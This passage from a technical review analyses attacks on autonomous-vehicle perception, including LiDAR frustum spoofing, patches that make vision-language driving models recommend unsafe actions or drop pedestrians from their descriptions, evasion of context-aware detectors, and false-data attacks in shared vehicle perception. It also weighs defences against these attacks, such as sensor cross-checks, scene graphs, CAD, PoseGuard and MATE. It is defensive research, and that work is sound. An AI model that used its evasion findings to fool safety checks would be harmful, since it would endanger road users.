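Keeping every disputed object would avoid this but would let injections through. One clue to a translation is a pair of unmatched tracks in the same direction, one from each sensor, which neither an injection nor a removal leaves. Hallyburton and colleagues suggest using nearby data to identify translations but didn't build a method to do it. Comparing scene graphs is one way to use relations between objects. Hallyburton and colleagues also note that an attacker who made the sensors disagree about every object would be easy to notice.

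A check that removes objects the sensors disagree about could also let an attacker hide a car from the tracker without interfering with the LiDAR. The printed patches that Cheng and colleagues used against fusion models also worked on a camera-only detector. If a patch hid a real car from the camera, the check would discard the correct LiDAR track. No study cited here has tested this combination.

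### How small a displacement the camera can reveal

Track-to-track fusion can detect a displacement only if it is large compared with the camera's error in estimating distance. *LET-3D-AP* modelled that error as proportional to distance. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) replaced parts of the predicted boxes in simulated scenes with their true values and found that distance was the largest source of error. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) corrects one cause of the distance error, but the correction helps mainly within 50 metres because the random error becomes too large beyond that.

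Those papers report detection scores, which don't convert directly into metres. *MapAnything* (2025) gives errors in metres, but for traffic signs rather than vehicles. With DepthPro, a general-purpose model that estimates distance from one image, the median position error rose steadily from 2.3 metres for signs 5 to 10 metres away to 5 metres for signs 25 to 30 metres away. Another model, Metric3D, had a median error of about 9 metres even at close range.

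The measurements stop at 30 metres. If DepthPro's error kept rising at the same rate, the median would be about 6.7 metres at 40 metres, or a standard deviation of about 10 metres if the errors are normally distributed. A detector trained on vehicles should do better, since it can learn how large cars usually are. In the *LET-3D-AP* tests, the best camera-based detectors scored very well once the scoring allowed errors of up to 10% of the distance. If about 95% of a detector's errors fell within that limit, its standard deviation at 40 metres would be 2 metres.

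A check that wrongly flags 1% of genuine objects has a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations. It catches a displacement equal to the threshold about half the time, and a displacement must be 1.6 standard deviations larger to be caught 95% of the time. The table applies this to a car at 40 metres and ignores the LiDAR's error, which is much smaller. The figures are calculated using assumed errors for stereo and radar that good equipment might achieve.

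| Second estimate of distance | Standard deviation at 40 m | Displacement caught half the time | Displacement caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, extrapolated from traffic signs | 10 m | 26 m | 42 m |
| One camera, 10% error | 4 m | 10 m | 17 m |
| One camera, 5% error | 2 m | 5 m | 8 m |
| Stereo, error of 1 pixel | 3.2 m | 8 m | 14 m |
| Stereo, error of a quarter of a pixel | 0.8 m | 2 m | 3.4 m |
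| Radar, error of half a metre | 0.5 m | 1.3 m | 2.1 m |

On favourable assumptions, the smallest displacement such a check could detect with one camera at 40 metres is therefore about 5 metres. Averaging over several frames would not help much, because a network that misestimates a car's size in one frame will probably make nearly the same error in the next.

A shift of 5 metres can cause harm. In the earlier calculation, a gradual attack moved a car's apparent position 5.8 metres over five frames and gave it a false speed of 6.4 metres per second, which made an unsafe gap on a motorway look safe. The good results for track-to-track fusion come from larger movements. In the plain false-positive attack, the false object started 15 metres from the autonomous car and ended 1 metre away. Hallyburton and colleagues used similar motion for the frustum attack and didn't report how the results varied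 with displacement.

Changes in apparent size could reveal smaller shifts. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high covers 37.5 pixels at 40 metres. If it moved back to 45.8 metres, it would shrink by about 13%, to 33 pixels, and the percentage would be the same for a car of any height. In a gradual frustum attack, the LiDAR track recedes but the car in the image stays the same size. A check could compare the two changes without knowing the car's distance, although ordinary errors of a pixel or two in the camera's bounding boxes would hide the slowest attacks.

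### What stereo and radar would add

Stereo cameras can estimate the distance to a car without assuming its size. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which presents a dataset for long-range driving, found that the best current stereo methods estimated distance more accurately than the best single-camera methods. Both became less accurate with distance, but stereo less so. The single-camera methods also consistently underestimated long distances.

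For a given error in pixels, the stereo error in metres still grows with the square of the distance. With the cameras in the table, which are half a metre apart, a quarter-pixel error produces a distance error of 0.8 metres at 40 metres and 3.2 metres at 80 metres. Stereo is therefore most useful for vehicles that are fairly close.

*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes a check that uses one LiDAR and two cameras. The software calculates the disparity between the two camera images, converts the LiDAR distances into equivalent disparities, and compares the two sets pixel by pixel. The paper also reports a baseline that matches whole objects between sensors, which detected only about 60% to 67% of attacks.

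For a car 40 metres away, the cameras in the table would record a disparity of 12.5 pixels. If an attacker moved the car's LiDAR points back to 46 metres, the disparity calculated from them would be 10.9 pixels. The 1.6-pixel difference would barely change an average taken over the whole image, because the car covers only a small part of it, so the software should compare the values for each object separately.

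In the Pratt School of Engineering's article, Hallyburton says stereo cameras are more likely to provide a reliable check. But he says that, as of 2022, nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether stereo and LiDAR data agree, or what to do when they don't. A car would also need several pairs of cameras to cover every direction.

Radar's error in range doesn't grow with distance in the same way, and its measurement of closing speed should expose a false speed of 6 metres per second before the false position stands out. But radar is weak at measuring direction, so in dense traffic the software may be unable to determine which of several nearby vehicles produced an echo, and could match the false LiDAR position to the wrong vehicle.

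A third sensor can also help show whether an object was added or removed. If LiDAR places the van at 35 metres but radar and the camera both place it at 20, their agreement is a reason to keep the nearer position. The attacker would then also have to falsify the radar data, as in MadRadar, and make the two false positions agree.

Comparing sensors cannot detect false data that matches across all of them. *Cross-Modal Phantom* added matching false camera and LiDAR data to 400 KITTI scenes and fooled a perception model in 85.5% of attempts. Because it changed recorded data instead of attacking real sensors, this figure measures how often the attack works once the false data matches and doesn't include the difficulty of achieving that match. The study also tested only added objects, not moved ones.

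### Comparing cameras and the models that read them

Two methods from 2026 look for disagreement using only camera images. Both could help protect the camera that the other checks rely on, but neither study tested its method on moved objects.

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for cars that drive with a single end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into driving commands without producing a list of objects. The detector takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, and a small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention module then compares the three views, and another compares the two moments. A final layer labels the newest images as normal or as one of three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, or noise that makes object detectors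 report many ghost objects.

On one simulated route, a continuous blur attack cut the driving score of an agent called Transfuser from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only one frame in 11, about twice a second, still cut the score to 36.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD2 on 11,210 examples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. AD2 labelled every test example correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. CyberDet, an existing detector about 20 times as large, labelled 98.1% correctly.

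AD2's perfect score applies to three attacks that were included in its training data. Two other methods, which were trained only to flag departures from normal images, caught the blur but had an overall accuracy of only 40%. An unfamiliar attack could therefore be much harder to detect. A LiDAR frustum attack leaves all the camera images genuine, so there would be no altered image for AD2 to detect. The painted pattern of Ju and colleagues shifts a vehicle's estimated position, but the pattern is physically on the vehicle, so overlapping cameras would record it consistently.

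Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare two models that read the same image. One draws boxes around objects, and the other performs instance segmentation, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. A box and a marked object count as consistent if they have the same label and overlap with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. The consistency score for the image is

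$$C=\frac{2\,N_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}},$$

where $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ are the numbers of objects that the two models find and $N_{\text{match}}$ is the number on which they agree. A low score raises an alarm.

The tests used 1,000 road images, 11 models and pixel noise designed to fool one of the models. Chen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was above 85% for all 30 pairs of models and reached 99.9% for the best pair.

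Surprisingly, the best pairs were models with similar designs. Noise made for one also disrupted the other, but it caused different errors in each, so their results agreed less than if only one had failed. When the attacker optimised the noise to fool both models in the same way, the average score rose to 0.52, compared with 0.1 or less for attacks on one model and 0.91 for clean images. The AUC was still 0.95.

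Those attacks changed a large share of the objects in each image, while a translation changes only one. If both models find the same 10 objects and an attacker moves one box in the detector's results so that it no longer matches, nine still match and the score is 0.9, almost the same as the average for clean images. A check for translation would have to score each object separately.

The check would also have to compare distance. Both models output positions in the image, so a car whose 3D box has moved from 25 metres to 32 can keep the same 2D box and the same marked pixels. Chen and colleagues suggest adding depth estimation in future work. The check could then compare distances, but the depth estimate would have the same errors as any other made from a single image.

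## Checks that compare relations between objects

A single camera measures distance poorly, but its images often show which of two vehicles is nearer. If a van hides part of a truck, the van is nearer. Software can therefore compare the near-to-far order of objects in the image with their order in the LiDAR data. The idea grew out of earlier work that searched single images for objects that didn't fit their surroundings.

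### Objects that don't fit the scene

Stickers on a stop sign can make a detector report a speed limit sign, but speed limit signs rarely stand beside a stop line and a zebra crossing. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used such mismatches to detect attacks. Their system, SCEME, works with a detector that proposes image regions and then classifies each one.

1. SCEME connects every region to all the others and to the scene as a whole.
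2. A network updates each region's features with information from the rest of the scene. The original features and the record of how they changed form the region's context profile.
3. For each type of object, another network has learned to compress and rebuild the profiles of genuine examples. If a stop sign carries the label "speed limit sign", the network for speed limit signs rebuilds its profile badly, and the large error raises an alarm.

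On everyday photographs, SCEME's AUC was 0.87 to 0.98 against digital noise and about 0.97 to 0.99 against simulated stickers. It found 54% of 1,000 altered stop signs while wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean regions. A version that used only each region's own features found 33%. The 0.1% rate applies to each region, and the detector proposes hundreds of regions per image. With 300 regions and independent errors, about a quarter of clean images would have at least one region wrongly flagged.

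*Exploring Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a check that works with any object detector. It turns the detected objects into a sentence in which each word gives an object's type and its cell in a 3 × 3 grid over the image. A language model then predicts each word from the others, and the check raises an alarm if the model assigns a low probability to any word.

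The check detected mislabelled and added objects with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90. For hidden objects, the AUC was 0.74 on images averaging 2.3 objects, but only 0.55, little better than chance, on images averaging 7.7. When one of eight objects disappears, the relations among the other seven still look normal, so this check would probably miss many removals in busy traffic.

Neither check suits a translation attack. Yin and colleagues chose a coarse grid partly so that small shifts of a box wouldn't matter, and a frustum attack leaves the camera's box where it was. They also argue that a change is less likely to cause a crash if it fits its context, as when a bus is reported as a car. That doesn't hold for a moved van, which fits the traffic as well at 35 metres as at 20. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a later system for autonomous vehicles that combines several kinds of reasoning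 and was tested in real driving, but it too looks for wrong labels.

Attackers can also take context into account. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the group behind the sentence check, attacks SCEME with noise designed both to fool the detector and to produce a normal context profile. In most tests, the noise fooled the detector over 85% of the time and passed SCEME over 80% of the time. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) reports that using context also helps against models whose internals the attacker can't access. At the highest noise level, attacks that ignored context succeeded 26% to 30% of the time, while attacks that used context and a few queries succeeded 56% to 66% of the time.

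### Two sensors, two scene graphs

Hallyburton and Pajic compare relations across sensors, so their method can flag a scene even if it looks normal. In 2021, Yin and colleagues left out relations such as "man riding a horse" because software couldn't predict them reliably enough. Vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text, have since made such relations easier to extract. Hallyburton and Pajic's proposed framework has five steps.

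1. A vision-language model receives the camera image with the prompt "Build a scene graph from this image." It returns triplets such as (van, in front of, truck).
2. A LiDAR detector finds 3D boxes, and fixed geometric rules produce a second graph from them. The rules cover "front of", "left of", "occluding", "following", "far from", "close to" and "next to". Some have an opposite, such as "behind", which the graph can leave out because the first relation implies it.
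3. Software tests each graph separately against common-sense knowledge and logical constraints. It could reject a graph in which two vehicles are each in front of the other, for example.
4. The software matches the objects in the two graphs, then compares the edges between matched objects.
5. It judges whether each disagreement comes from noise or an attack, and sensor fusion gives less weight to the inconsistent data.

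The case studies cover the two graphs and the comparison between them. Hallyburton and Pajic largely leave the common-sense test and a way to separate noise from attacks to future work. The common-sense test would rarely detect a translation attack, because a van is as normal behind a truck as in front of one.

The comparison works only if both graphs use words the same way. Suppose a van and a truck are driving away from the self-driving car, with the van nearer. From the camera's viewpoint the van is in front of the truck, but in the direction of travel it is behind. The prompt doesn't specify which meaning to use. Below, "in front of" means nearer to the self-driving car.

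### The van and the truck

The main case study is a scene from the CARLA driving simulator with a nearby car, a van and a bicycle at medium distance, and a truck further away. The attack moves the van's LiDAR box away from the self-driving car. The box still matches the camera's box around the van, but the van's relation to the truck now differs between the two graphs.

The paper gives no distances, so suppose the van is at 20 metres and the truck at 45. If the attacker moves the van to 55 metres, the LiDAR graph has the truck in front, while the camera graph still has the van in front. If the attacker moves the van to 40 metres, both graphs have the van in front, so comparing the order misses the attack. A "close to" rule might catch it, because the gap to the truck has shrunk from 25 metres to 5. But the vision-language model would then have to judge the gap from the image, which brings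 back the problem of estimating distance.

The table compares the order test with the simpler test of overlap in the image. It treats the van as a flat rectangle 2 metres wide, as in the earlier calculations.

| Van's position in the LiDAR data | Order of van and truck | Gap to the truck | IoU with the camera's box at real size | Width needed for an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | Unchanged | 17 m | 0.51 | 2.0 m |
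| 40 m | Unchanged | 5 m | 0.25 | 2.8 m |
| 55 m | Reversed | 10 m | 0.13 | 3.9 m |

In this example, moving the van far enough to reverse the order should already fail simpler tests. At 55 metres, its box would have to be almost 4 metres wide to keep an IoU of 0.5. If a system already limits width and requires an IoU of at least 0.5, checking the order of objects helps most when another object stands just beyond the van's true position, at 20 to 28 metres. For instance, a bicycle at 25 metres would reveal a move to 28 metres that the other two tests accept. The order test is more useful in systems that don't check the finished 3D box against the image, as in the KITTI attacks on Frustum PointNets.

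A reversed edge also doesn't show which object moved. The van may have moved back, or the truck may have moved forward. If there were also a bicycle at 25 metres, moving the van to 55 metres would reverse two edges, and the van is the only object they share. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest that software could use such patterns to work out what the attacker changed.

Relations between objects help less when an attacker adds or removes an object. Comparing the sensors' lists of bounding boxes already reveals an object that only one sensor detects, and the relations don't show whether the attacker added it to that sensor's data or removed it from the other's.

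### Three cases and no error rates

An appendix adds two cases from the nuScenes recordings, in which the attacker moves a pedestrian and a van away from the self-driving car. In both, the graphs disagree after the attack. Hallyburton and Pajic analysed other scenes, but they don't report how many attacks the method caught or how often it raised false alarms. In all three published cases, the attacker moves an object away from the car by editing the finished boxes directly.

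These cases show that a vision-language model can extract a relation that exposes a frustum attack, but they can't show how often it would do so on the road. Hallyburton's dissertation, *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (2025), still describes the work as feasibility studies.

Hallyburton and Pajic call their method the first to detect such attacks with the sensors of a single vehicle. Track-to-track fusion, which Hallyburton and colleagues tested on 171 scenes in 2023, had already stopped nearly all the false tracks from frustum attacks on one vehicle. That method discards tracks that don't match but doesn't diagnose an attack, so whether the new method is the first depends on whether discarding false tracks counts as detection.

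The order of objects by distance can be correct even when the distance estimates are wrong. If a camera model overestimates every distance by 10%, perhaps because the road slopes, comparing its distances directly with LiDAR could flag many genuine objects, but their order would still be correct. Where one vehicle hides part of another, the image shows which is nearer without any distance estimate.

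### Wrong relations

A scene with $n$ objects has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If the camera graph gets each pair right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong relation is

$$1-p^{\,n(n-1)/2}.$$

With four objects and $p=0.99$, about 6% of images contain an error. Ten objects form 45 pairs, which raises the share to 36%, or to 90% if $p=0.95$. An alarm for every disagreement would therefore be useless in busy traffic unless $p$ were very close to 1.

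Pairs of objects at similar distances cause most of the difficulty. If two cars are at 40 and 44 metres and the camera's distance estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the camera would put the cars in the wrong order about 8% of the time. The software could ignore pairs that are only a few metres apart, but an attacker could then move an object slightly past another without raising an alarm.

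Tests of vision-language models suggest that their spatial judgements fall well short of 99% accuracy. *SpatiaLab* (2026) contains 1,400 questions about real images, covering relative position, depth, occlusion, orientation, size, navigation and 3D geometry. InternVL3.5-72B answered 54.93% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 87.57% for humans. Many of these questions are harder than ordering two vehicles on a road, and models released since then probably do better, so 54.93% isn't an estimate of $p$.

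*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) finds that models tend to judge higher objects to be farther away, as they are in most photographs. In two existing test sets, this shortcut gave the right answer for 81% and 61% of the depth questions and the wrong answer for about 10%. All the models tested, from three families, did much worse on the questions where the shortcut fails.

On a flat road the shortcut works if the model uses the position of the wheels, but it can fail if the model uses the position of the whole vehicle. For example, if the camera is 1.6 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the centre of a truck 4 metres high and 20 metres away is 20 pixels above the horizon, while the centre of a van 2 metres high and 45 metres away is 13 pixels below it. A model that relied on the height of these centres would report the truck as further away than the van, and the check would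 raise an alarm on genuine data.

*ScenePilot-4K* (2026), a driving benchmark, includes measures of a model's errors in distance and angle, both from the self-driving car to other road users and between those road users. Developers could use these measures to decide which relations are reliable enough to compare.

### Missing relations and empty roads

A free-form scene graph can also leave relations out. If the model lists the van and the truck but doesn't relate them, the software has no edge to compare. Asking the model about every pair of objects would supply the missing relations but take longer.

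On an empty road there may be no other object to compare with. The table gives the chance that an attack moves an object past at least one other, if the others are at random distances along the road. These chances are for the case where both graphs are perfect, so a real check would catch fewer attacks by order alone.

| Displacement | One other object every 15 m | One other object every 50 m |
|---|---|---|
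| 5 m | 28% | 10% |
| 15 m | 63% | 26% |
| 30 m | 86% | 45% |

With one other object every 50 metres, the 5.8-metre shift in the motorway example would change the order only about 11% of the time. If the vehicle ahead were the only object in view, the shift could not change the order.

### Time to produce a graph

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, measured how long vision-language models took on an A100, a data-centre processor. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 21 metres. The newer NVILA took 80 milliseconds, within the 100 or so that driving software typically allows. Compressing LLaVA-7B to save memory slowed it to 2.2 seconds at 8-bit precision and 11.7 seconds at 4-bit.

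Those models answered short questions about a traffic sign, a steering direction or a single car. A scene graph with dozens of triplets requires much more text, so it would take longer to produce on the same equipment, and a car's computer has less processing power to spare. Hallyburton and Pajic propose using large models to prepare training data and a smaller, specialised network to produce graphs while the car is driving. EGTR, an existing network of this kind, detects objects and predicts their relations together, but developers would need suitable driving data to train it.

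### Attacks on the camera's graph

The comparison assumes that an attacker who falsifies the LiDAR data leaves the camera graph intact. Coordinated attacks such as the one in *Cross-Modal Phantom* break this assumption by giving both sensors the same false object. An attacker can also target the vision-language model.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in CARLA, with patterned patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. The models recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted in 73.5% to 76% of frames, whereas without a patch they recommended inappropriate actions in 4% to 6%.

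The effect on the scene descriptions matters more for a scene graph. The share of frames in which a model mentioned the pedestrian fell by 46 to 71 percentage points, from 92% to 21% in the worst case. The false descriptions were fluent, so their wording gave no sign of an error. Successful attacks lasted an average of six to eight consecutive frames, spaced half a second apart, so requiring several frames to agree would not have filtered out the error.

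As with track-to-track fusion, a patch that hid a pedestrian from the camera could lead the software to discard the LiDAR's correct detection of that pedestrian. Fernandez and colleagues didn't ask the models for scene graphs, and their patches aimed to make the road seem clear or make the car turn. It is still unknown how easily a patch could reverse the order of a van and a truck.

Distance limits some of these attacks. The patches worked best at 10 to 25 metres. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a pattern on a vehicle succeeded 78% of the time at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres.

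MohajerAnsari and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about vision-language models. They fine-tuned six of them, one task at a time, to recognise traffic signs, choose a steering direction and detect cars, then tested them with shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on vehicles. The six models' average accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points for signs, 8 for steering and 5 for cars. Ordinary networks lost between 33 and 73 points.

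The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of attack. Other researchers had developed the shadows, road patches and camouflage against ordinary networks, whereas Fernandez and colleagues optimised their patches by querying a driving vision-language model. A model can resist attacks designed for other networks and still be vulnerable to one designed for it. A vision-language model could therefore help as a second check while attackers target only the main detector, but it may help less once they also target the check.

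Fine-tuning also helps match objects between graphs because it makes the models' boxes more accurate. For cars, the six models' average IoU with the correct boxes was between 0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.93 and 0.99 afterwards. An off-the-shelf model might correctly report "van in front of truck" but place its boxes too inaccurately for the software to identify which van is in front. A separate image detector could supply the boxes, if the model attached its relations to them.

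### Smoothing graphs over time

Combining several frames is one way to deal with unreliable graphs. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) does this for headsets and phones that overlay virtual objects on the real world. In its system, CADAR, a vision-language model produces a graph for each video frame. CADAR matches each object to its earlier appearances and compares the new description and visual features with the past ones. It reports a removal if an important object is missing for two consecutive frames, and an addition if a new object seems implausible in the scene.

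CADAR classified 80.1% of its test cases correctly, compared with 69.4% for the next best method, but this is far below the reliability emergency braking requires. CADAR also compares features and descriptions, which a LiDAR frustum attack leaves unchanged in the camera image. A version for driving would have to track relations in both camera and LiDAR data, and Hallyburton and Pajic list consistency over time among their next steps. Smoothing over time would remove brief mistakes, but a model's errors from confusing height with distance could recur in every frame.

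*Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (2025) describes a related system that compares each new graph with stored graphs of the genuine scene. A car has no such reference for moving traffic, though it could use one for buildings and road signs along a mapped route.

*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) describes a way to combine conflicting facts from several sources for driving. Its software converts the facts to a common map and looks for the description of the scene that disagrees least with them, giving more weight to reliable sources. It also records the source of each fact, which would help trace a false position to the LiDAR. The software isn't an attack detector, and its weighting could favour the attacker. LiDAR is normally the best source of distance, so a system that gives it the most weight could accept the van's false position and treat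 the correct relation in the image as the error.

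## Moved objects in data shared between vehicles

A single camera has to estimate distance, but another vehicle can often measure it. If malicious code makes a self-driving car's LiDAR report a van at 35 metres when it is 20 metres away, the LiDAR of a car in the next lane still records the van's true position. In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside sensors share such data, mainly so that each vehicle can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. But sharing also lets a dishonest participant change where objects appear to be to another car without tampering with that car's sensors.

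### What vehicles share

Vehicles can share data at three stages of processing.

- In early fusion, they exchange raw data such as LiDAR points. This keeps the most detail but takes the most bandwidth.
- In intermediate fusion, each vehicle's network turns its sensor data into an overhead grid of learned numbers, called features. The receiving car combines the grids and detects objects in the result.
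- In late fusion, they exchange finished bounding boxes or tracks, which take very little bandwidth.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, describe intermediate fusion as the dominant approach.

Communication standards require vehicles to sign their messages. A valid signature proves which registered participant sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the contents are true. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* points out that an attacker who controls a participating vehicle can change the data before the vehicle signs it. Secure hardware could certify that a vehicle runs the right software, but Zhang and colleagues consider the added delay unsuitable for real-time use. It also wouldn't help if an attacker had used a laser to spoof the vehicle's LiDAR, because the right software would then be processing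 false points.

### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* tested how well one dishonest vehicle could add or remove a car at a chosen place. It used 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, with three to five connected vehicles per scenario. An addition succeeded if any detected box overlapped the chosen place, and a removal succeeded if no box overlapped the real car.

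| Shared data | Car added | Car removed |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | 86% | 87% |
| Features | 90% | 99% |
| Bounding boxes | 99% | 0.3% |

Removal attacks almost always fail when vehicles share bounding boxes, because one honest vehicle's box is enough to keep the target car in the list. Translation avoids this problem because, according to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker can send a slightly shifted box that replaces the correct one when the receiving vehicle merges overlapping boxes.

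The same 2023 study proposed a defence called CAD (Collaborative Anomaly Detection).

1. Each vehicle divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas, and sends this map to the others with the motion of each object.
2. The receiving car uses the motion to adjust all the maps to the same moment.
3. It looks for places that one vehicle marks as occupied and another as free. If $O_i$ is the area that vehicle $i$ marks as occupied and $F_j$ the area that vehicle $j$ marks as free, the conflicting area is $\bigcup_{i,j}(O_i\cap F_j)$.
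4. It merges the maps, treats conflicting areas as unknown unless its own map covers them, and compares the result with the detected boxes. A box over free space suggests an added object, and an occupied area without a box suggests a removed one.

The attacker can send a false map that avoids conflicts in step 3. Step 4 is harder to evade because the false object has to appear in the final detections, where it can conflict with maps from honest vehicles.

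CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate below 3%. In the detailed results, it detected a lower share, 81% to 84% of attempts, perhaps because these results include failed attempts, which left nothing to detect. The whole process took 92 milliseconds. When random frames arrived a tenth of a second late, CAD detected about 60% of added objects if it adjusted the maps for time and 35% if it did not.

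CAD needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the place under attack. In the simulated scenarios, honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. A second attacker reduced the detection rate by 5% on average. In one test on recordings from three real cars, an attack hid a vehicle approaching from behind as the victim merged into that vehicle's lane. CAD raised a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision.

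CAD should have two chances to detect a large translation. If an attacker moves the van from 20 metres to 35, the false box covers free road, and the van's true position is occupied but has no box. A small translation leaves much less evidence. The box for an invented car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 8 square metres of free road, while shifting the box of a real car that size half a metre sideways covers only about 2.3 square metres of it.

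### Shifting a car by half a metre

In PosePert, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker has a copy of the detection network and controls one of the vehicles that share features. The attacker sends altered features for the part of the grid around a target car, matching those the car would produce if it stood slightly to one side or faced a slightly different way.

Honest vehicles still send features for the object's true position, so the attacker amplifies its false features to outweigh them. A small network then adjusts the false features to suit the scene. Removing the object and adding it at the new position works badly because the old and new bounding boxes overlap and the two changes interfere.

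In single-frame tests, the attack aimed to shift a car's detected box by 0.5 to 2 metres and rotate it by up to 10 degrees. It counted as a success if the detected box overlapped the intended one with an IoU above 0.5. The success rate was 75% to 94% in simulated cases and 76% in cases based on real recordings. Some of these cases would have counted as successes without any attack, since a car's true box already overlaps enough with a box half a metre away. In simulation, an older attack met the same threshold in 9% to 15% of cases, even though on average it moved the boxes no closer to the intended position.

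To affect driving, the attacker repeats the shift over several frames and keeps the car's apparent position within half a metre of the truth. In recorded scenes, three such frames added up to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which led to errors of roughly 3 to 5 metres in the prediction software's output. The painted pattern of Ju and colleagues worked similarly, through a small but steady false drift.

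Zhang and colleagues counted a scene as dangerous if the software predicted that the target would come within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of simulated scenes, depending on the models and the attacker's access, but in only 7% to 11% of scenes from real recordings. The headline figure of "up to 50%" therefore comes from the simulated case most favourable to the attacker.

They also ran the attack in the CARLA driving simulator, where the victim's car responded to the false detections as it drove.

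- When the attack shifted a car from the next lane towards the victim's lane, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases. Its speed fell by 11.7 km/h on average, or 52%, within a second.
- When the attack shifted a stopped car out of the victim's lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Two of the published examples ended in collisions, at about 12 and 13 km/h.

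These results are stronger than those for the LiDAR frustum attack, whose effects researchers followed only as far as tracks and predicted paths. They show that moving a real object a small distance can cause a crash in a complete, if simplified, driving system. But only the victim and the attacker shared data, so no honest third vehicle could contradict the false features. The team also reports searching for roads on which the victim would respond, and when they repeated the test, the victim didn't brake on some of those roads. The rates therefore don't apply to ordinary traffic.

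### Checking one object at a time

Earlier defences mostly missed these shifts. LUCIA, for example, compares whole feature grids to decide how much to trust each vehicle. A grid has about 140,000 cells and the attack changes well under 1% of them, so the attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. CAD detected 47% to 73% of the larger shifts in simulation, but only 4.6% of shifts below half a metre.

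Zhang and colleagues propose a detector called PoseGuard, which examines individual objects in three stages.

1. It selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's own planned path.
2. It compares each object's position in the shared result with its position according to the car's own sensors. If the two agree, it accepts the object.
3. For the remaining objects, it cuts out the features around the object from each vehicle's grid and measures how much they differ. A large difference raises an alarm.

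The table gives the results of the single-frame tests, which used only the third stage. The alarm threshold flagged 5% of unattacked cases. The "basic" attack sends shifted features without amplifying or correcting them.

| Fusion model and data | Basic attack succeeds | PoseGuard detects it | Full attack succeeds | PoseGuard detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 42% | 9% | 75% | 96% |
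| V2VNet, simulated | 68% | 15% | 94% | 99% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 62% | 10% | 93% | 98% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 58% | 9% | 76% | 81% |

PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification, not the displacement. Its detection rate for the basic attack is little above its false-alarm rate, although that attack successfully moved the box in 42% to 68% of cases. On the real recordings, amplification alone raised the attack's success rate only from 58% to 59%, but raised PoseGuard's detection rate from 9% to 68%, so an attacker there would do better without it. The published tests don't include the learned correction without amplification, which could be harder to detect than either version in the table.

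When the shift stayed within half a metre over several frames, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of attacks in simulation and 49% to 53% on real recordings, again with a 5% false-alarm rate. CAD detected 5% to 13%. PoseGuard also flagged all 22 CARLA runs. It adds less than 5 milliseconds per frame, but a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a check that runs ten times a second. If errors in successive frames were independent, an object that reached the third stage in every frame would cause a false alarm about every 2 seconds.

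The second stage also has little to work with when the car's own sensors can't detect the object, which is when shared data is most useful.

### Estimating trust

CAD and PoseGuard look for false objects. The Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE), which Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) present in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, also estimates which participants are sending them. It combines tracks from several participants and infers how trustworthy each participant and each track is.

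First, MATE estimates what each participant should be able to see. A participant that doesn't report a van may be sending false data, or a wall may be blocking its view. Hallyburton and Pajic trace the paths of the participant's LiDAR beams to find its field of view, which changes as vehicles move.

MATE then compares the tracks inside that field of view with those the participant reports. A reported track counts as agreement, and a track the participant should have reported but didn't counts as disagreement. Each comparison becomes a piece of evidence, which the paper calls a pseudomeasurement because no sensor measures trust directly. Each pseudomeasurement has a value $v$, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for full disagreement, and a weight $w$.

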